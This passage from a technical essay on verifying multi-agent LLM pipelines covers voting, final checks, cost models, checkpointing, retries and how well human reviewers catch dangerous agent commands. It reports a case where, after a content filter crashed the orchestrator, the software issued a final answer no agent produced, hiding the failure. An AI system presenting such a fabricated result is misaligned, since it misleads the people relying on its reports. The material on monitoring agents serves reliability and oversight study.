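Other results involve judgement. A ledger entry can't settle whether the company should sell a division, or whether the report left out the most important figure. Software can check the numbers and quotations in the argument, but that may make the conclusion look better supported than it is. Similarly, in the insecure code, incomplete defences had a higher average exploitability score than missing ones (17.7 compared with 10.7), and the researchers point out that a visible but weak defence can lead later reviewers to assume that the problem is solved.

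One way to reduce this risk is to mark which statements have passed a check, what they were checked against, and which are unchecked. A reviewer can then spend less time on the arithmetic and more on the recommendation to sell. The reviewer should also read the original request before the report, because omissions are hard to notice in a document that seems complete.

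## What each safeguard costs and where to place it

A final check costs money to run, and someone has to deal with every report it stops. Voting uses more model calls but needs nobody's attention. To compare them, add up what each arrangement costs over 1,000 reports:

total cost = *a* × model calls + *d* × hours of delay + *S* × stops + *H* × silent errors.

Suppose a model call costs *a* = $0.10, a person spends *S* = $20 worth of time handling each stopped report, and a wrong report that goes unnoticed does *H* = $1,000 of damage. Nobody is waiting for the report, so *d*, the cost of an hour's delay, is zero. The final check is one extra model call that catches 90% of wrong reports and stops 2% of right ones. All these numbers are illustrative.

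| Arrangement | Model calls | Calls in sequence | Stops | Silent errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 3,000 | 3 | 0 | 59 | $59,100 |
| Three-way vote at every stage, independent errors | 9,000 | 3 | 0 | 3.5 | $4,400 |
| The same vote, error correlation of 0.4 | 9,000 | 3 | 0 | 45 | $45,700 |
| One final check | 4,000 | 4 | 72 | 6 | $7,700 |
| Vote (correlation of 0.4) and final check | 10,000 | 4 | 59 | 4.5 | $6,700 |

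If errors are independent, voting is clearly the best single safeguard, and a final check would have to catch 94% of wrong reports to leave as few as voting does. At a correlation of 0.4, voting removes only 14 of the 59 errors, so a final check would need to catch only about 24% of them to do equally well on silent errors.

### When the ranking changes

The result is very sensitive to the correlation. Under the earlier beta-binomial model, the vote and the final check cost the same at a correlation of only about 0.02. The panels of different models described earlier had correlations of 0.19 or more, though on tasks where their error rates were well above 2%.

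The final check is worth having only if a silent error costs more than about $29, so it would be wasted on a summary that hardly anyone reads. At a correlation of 0.4, the vote is worthwhile only if an error costs at least $43. It also stops being worthwhile once a call costs more than about $2.30, which is quite possible if each call is an agent working for an hour.

The case for using both in the last row of the table assumes that the check still catches 90% of the errors the vote leaves. Those are mostly errors that several readers share, and a checker that is also a language model may share them too. If the check catches less than about 88% of them, adding the vote is no longer worthwhile.

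The 90% is the least certain number here. The critics in Barrak's experiment corrected 27% of the wrong answers they received, barely above the 24% threshold. A program that compares figures with the ledger could do far better, but only on errors in those figures. The model also assigns every silent error the same price and assumes that whoever handles a stop always gets it right.

### What extra calls cost in practice

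Measured overheads vary widely. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) found that verification multiplied tool-using agents' model calls by 1.6 to 2.2 and their token use by 2.0 to 2.8. Tokens rose faster because plans and verification messages pile up in the context, and the model rereads them at each call. Some tasks also use far more tokens than the average. With one small model, 5% of tasks used at least 355,000 tokens because the verifier kept blocking actions and the agent kept revising them.

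Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Sherlock* that a single verifier can multiply cost by up to 53.2 and delay by up to 28.9. These are worst cases, measured against calls to an 8-billion-parameter model, which are already very cheap. Spending more did not reliably improve accuracy. On a tool-use benchmark where the model alone scored 65.8%, a judge model raised accuracy to 71.4% when it picked one of several samples, but cut it to 39.7% when it wrote out the majority answer itself.

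Checking with ordinary code is much cheaper than checking with a language model. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, rule-based tools cost a fraction of a cent per citation, and a language model cost about 100 times as much. Agents that made several lookups cost two to five times more than the language model but did not perform correspondingly better.

The delay a safeguard adds depends on whether its calls can run in parallel. In *ChannelGuard* (2026), calls by GPT-5 planners, workers and synthesizers took about 7.9, 6.9 and 7.7 seconds, so a chain of all three would take around 22 seconds. A verifier call took 2.4 seconds, but the system drew five samples for every worker output. Running those samples one after another would add 12 seconds, while running them in parallel would add about 2.4 seconds at the same cost.

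### Early checks, late checks and long chains

As with the file transfer, early checks can save work. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) presents a system that turns descriptions of optimisation problems into code and runs its checks before the coding and debugging stages. The checks use about 300 to 660 tokens each, and the paper reports that they reduce total computation.

An early check saves little work in the running example. If it catches 90% of the reader's errors, it stops 18 jobs early and avoids 36 of 3,000 model calls. It cannot catch errors that the analyst and writer make afterwards, so about 41 wrong reports remain, compared with 6 after the final check. If the reader were wrong on 40% of its jobs, the early check would save 720 calls and be well worth adding.

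In a longer chain, the best spacing balances the price of checking against the work that an error spoils. Suppose a check costs as much as *V* steps, each step fails with probability *p*, and a segment that fails its check has to run again. Checking every *k* steps then adds roughly *V*/*k* + *pk* to the cost of each step, which is lowest when

*k* = √(*V*/*p*).

With a 2% error rate and a check that costs as much as one step, *k* is about 7 steps. On this reasoning, a three-stage pipeline needs only the final check, and a 50-step chain needs about seven checks. A checking program that costs a hundredth as much as a model call should run after every step.

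Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive a more exact version of this rule. In tests with GPT-6 Astra, they correctly predicted the best interval for every level of checking overhead they tried, although an ordinary program did the checking. The rule also assumes that rerunning a segment gives it a fresh chance of success, which isn't true if the reader always misreads a document.

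Ro and colleagues planted errors in more than 100 workflows to decide where to place checks. Errors in the last stage did the most damage, because no later agent could correct them, followed by errors in the first. They therefore check the last stage first, then the first stage, then the middle stages that combine the most inputs. For the same budget, this order gave higher accuracy than placing checks randomly or evenly. Middle stages rank last because later agents often repaired errors made there. In the example, however, the writer cannot repair the analyst's totals, so a check on those totals deserves a higher priority than this order gives it.

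Errors in failed runs tend to start early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to annotate 95 failed multi-agent runs. The error typically entered 18% of the way through a run, and another two thirds of the run passed before it surfaced. In 68 runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7 of them. According to the annotations, an independent reviewer reading the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the errors. Nobody reran the tasks to confirm this, and no human gave a second opinion on the annotations.

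People also benefit from checking partway through a long task. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 participants monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. Checks at intervals chosen by a timing model cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Later stages can start while a check is still running. Ro and colleagues' system does this and discards the later stages' work if the check fails. If a check rejects 4% of the reader's outputs, this wastes at most two calls on each of 40 reports in 1,000. On three benchmarks, the system cut the average time to a fully verified result by 22% to 49%.

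Running a check later works only while the pipeline can still discard its work. Once the pipeline has emailed the report, paid an invoice or deleted a file, a later check can reveal the mistake but not reverse it. The check has to finish before such an action, even if that slows the pipeline.

Retries are also risky here, because an agent that doesn't receive confirmation of a payment cannot tell whether it went through and may pay twice. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark, UndoBench, in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. A standard remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request. In LIMBO, another benchmark they cite, putting a key on every write cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. The orchestrating software should assign the key, because a model may word the same request differently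 the second time.

### What splitting the work gains and loses

Every extra agent adds a handoff where a check could go, but where information can also get lost. Rong He (2026) models this in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* with a tree of agents. *N* findings enter at the bottom, each agent summarises what it receives, and the root agent at the top writes the answer. *Yield* is the expected number of findings that reach the answer. *Integrity* is the probability that nothing wrong enters the root's context. That context persists for the whole task, while the other agents' contexts disappear.

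An agent that receives *b* items keeps each one with probability *Cb*^(−δ), so crowding makes it lose more. If the tree has *k* levels and every agent receives the same number of items, that number is *N*^(1/*k*), and

yield = *C*^*k* μ^(*k*−1) *N*^(1−δ),

where μ is the probability that an agent's brief leads to the work its sender wanted. The last factor does not contain *k*. Smaller contexts lose less at each level, but the losses over all the levels multiply to the same amount. Each extra level therefore only multiplies the yield by *C*μ. If each item the root reads is wrong with probability ε,

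integrity = (1 − ε)^(*N*^(1/*k*)).

The study estimates δ at 0.34 from 600 traces of research agents, based on which search results they later opened. *C* is 0.571, the share of single-result searches after which the agent used the result in its next turn. μ is 0.939, estimated from 1,012 of the traces Cemri and colleagues released. An extra level therefore loses about 46% of the findings. The next table applies these values to 100 findings, with ε set to 2% for illustration.

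| Levels | Items the root reads | Findings that reach the answer | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 11.9 | 13% |
| 2 | 10 | 6.4 | 82% |
| 3 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 91% |

Yield multiplied by integrity is highest with two levels. The yield constants come from real traces, though *C* also counts results that the agent was right to ignore. The gain in integrity is less well supported because it comes from the formula, which assumes that a summary of ten findings is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding. If every wrong finding survives into its summary, the root's context is clean only when all 100 findings are right, and splitting the work doesn't improve integrity. Checking each summary before the root reads it could make the assumption more realistic. Rong He also acknowledges that the formula is too harsh in treating one wrong item as total failure.

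Splitting a big job among agents can still save money. A single agent's token use grew as the number of rounds to the power of 1.39, so long sessions became disproportionately expensive. For the same spending, two levels of agents delivered more findings than one only above about 403 findings, far more than a short company report contains.

### Why trying again may repeat the error

Rerunning the same model is the easiest response when a check stops a run, but many errors recur. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) drew 24 independent answers per problem from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Between 41% and 78% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and benchmark, repeated an earlier wrong answer to the same problem. For code, an answer counted as a repeat if it failed the public tests with exactly the same output as an earlier one.

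Showing the model its failed attempt can make this worse. In mathematics, where the only feedback was that the answer was incorrect, the two models repeated the previous wrong answer 56% to 61% of the time, compared with 17% to 21% for fresh samples. More detailed feedback helped with code. Across all three benchmarks, adding feedback to the previous answer cut the average rate of immediate repeats from 62.8% to 35.9%.

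*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found the same anchoring in small code models. When the prompt included the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that telling a small model only that it was wrong and asking again gave small and inconsistent gains. Larger models may make better use of a failed attempt, but a first retry is safer if it starts from the original document and adds only the reason for the stop, such as "the divisions do not add up to the total".

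### Rollback and recovery blocks

Rolling back to a saved state (a checkpoint) avoids rerunning the stages that were right. But when an error is silent, the saved state may already be wrong. *A Backward/Forward Recovery Approach for the Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient Method* (2015), a study of scientific computing, notes that it is often impossible to tell when a silent error occurred, and therefore which checkpoint is valid. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) solves this by running a check immediately before saving. In the example, the software would save the reader's figures only after they pass their assertions.

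Restoring a clean state is not enough if the agent then follows the same bad plan. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or replanning, but none of these responses fully removed the error. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together but keeps a memory of earlier attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) similarly treats what to remember as a separate decision from when to review and where to resume.

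A more thorough remedy is to do the job differently the second time. Randell (1975), in *System structure for software fault tolerance*, proposed the *recovery block*, which works as follows:

1. Save the current state.
2. Run the primary version of the program.
3. Apply an acceptance test to the result, and continue if it passes.
4. If it fails, restore the saved state and run an alternate version, then test again.
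5. If every alternate fails, report an error.

The method targets leftover design faults as well as occasional hardware malfunctions (Randell 1978, reprint). Avižienis contrasts it with N-version programming, where one general voting rule can serve many programs. An acceptance test has to be written for each service, so the method saves computation but requires more design work.

Suppose the reader's acceptance test catches 90% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of right ones. The alternate is a different model that reads an image of the page. Each model errs on 2% of jobs, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. Over 1,000 jobs, the test rejects 18 of the reader's wrong answers and about 20 of its right ones, and the alternate runs on those 38 jobs. It is wrong on about 7 of the 18, but the test catches most of these too. About 3 wrong figures get through, 7 or 8 jobs go to a person, and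 the recovery block makes 1,038 model calls. A three-way vote would make 3,000 calls and let through 15 wrong figures. The recovery block's advantage depends almost entirely on the test, which has to work equally well on both models' answers.

*CAX-Agent* (2026), which writes scripts for engineering simulations, uses a similar arrangement. A local model makes the first attempt, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 can take over the repair if the simulation fails. The software, not the model, limits the number of retries.

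The last step of the recovery block is easy to get wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 58 runs of one multi-agent system, and in 26 of them a content filter crashed the orchestrator. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced, which turned a loud failure into a silent one.

### What frequent stops do to reviewers

The cost model's fixed $20 doesn't account for the limited attention of the person who handles stopped reports. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands, including one clearly dangerous command per session. Testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, about 17% when they appeared early in a session and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the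 same commands.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since the study supported its decision to replace most prompts with the classifier. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they may have cared less about damage. But real users of the product approve 97% of permission prompts, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an independent analysis, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80 of these, users had let the agent proceed without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

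If reviewers in the running example caught only 13.6% of the 53 wrong reports that the final check stopped, they would release about 46 of them. With the 6 that the check missed, 52 wrong reports would go out, only 7 fewer than the 59 with no safeguard. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because about three quarters of the stopped reports are wrong, whereas most permission prompts are for harmless commands.

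The proportion of stopped reports that are wrong falls as the pipeline improves. If only 6 reports in 1,000 were wrong, the same check would stop about 25, of which 5 would be wrong. Reviewers would learn that most stops are false alarms just as the remaining errors became harder to spot. A designer should readjust the check whenever the agents improve.

Reviewers may also disagree about what justifies stopping the pipeline. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people who labelled 125 agent actions as risky or safe agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52. A factual discrepancy is easier to judge. A reviewer who reads "The report gives revenue of 280 million, but the ledger entries add up to 300 million" knows what to check, while one who reads "low confidence" has to reread the whole report. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its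 permission prompts. The difference suggests that people still exercise judgement when they have something substantial to decide, though plans may simply contain more to object to.
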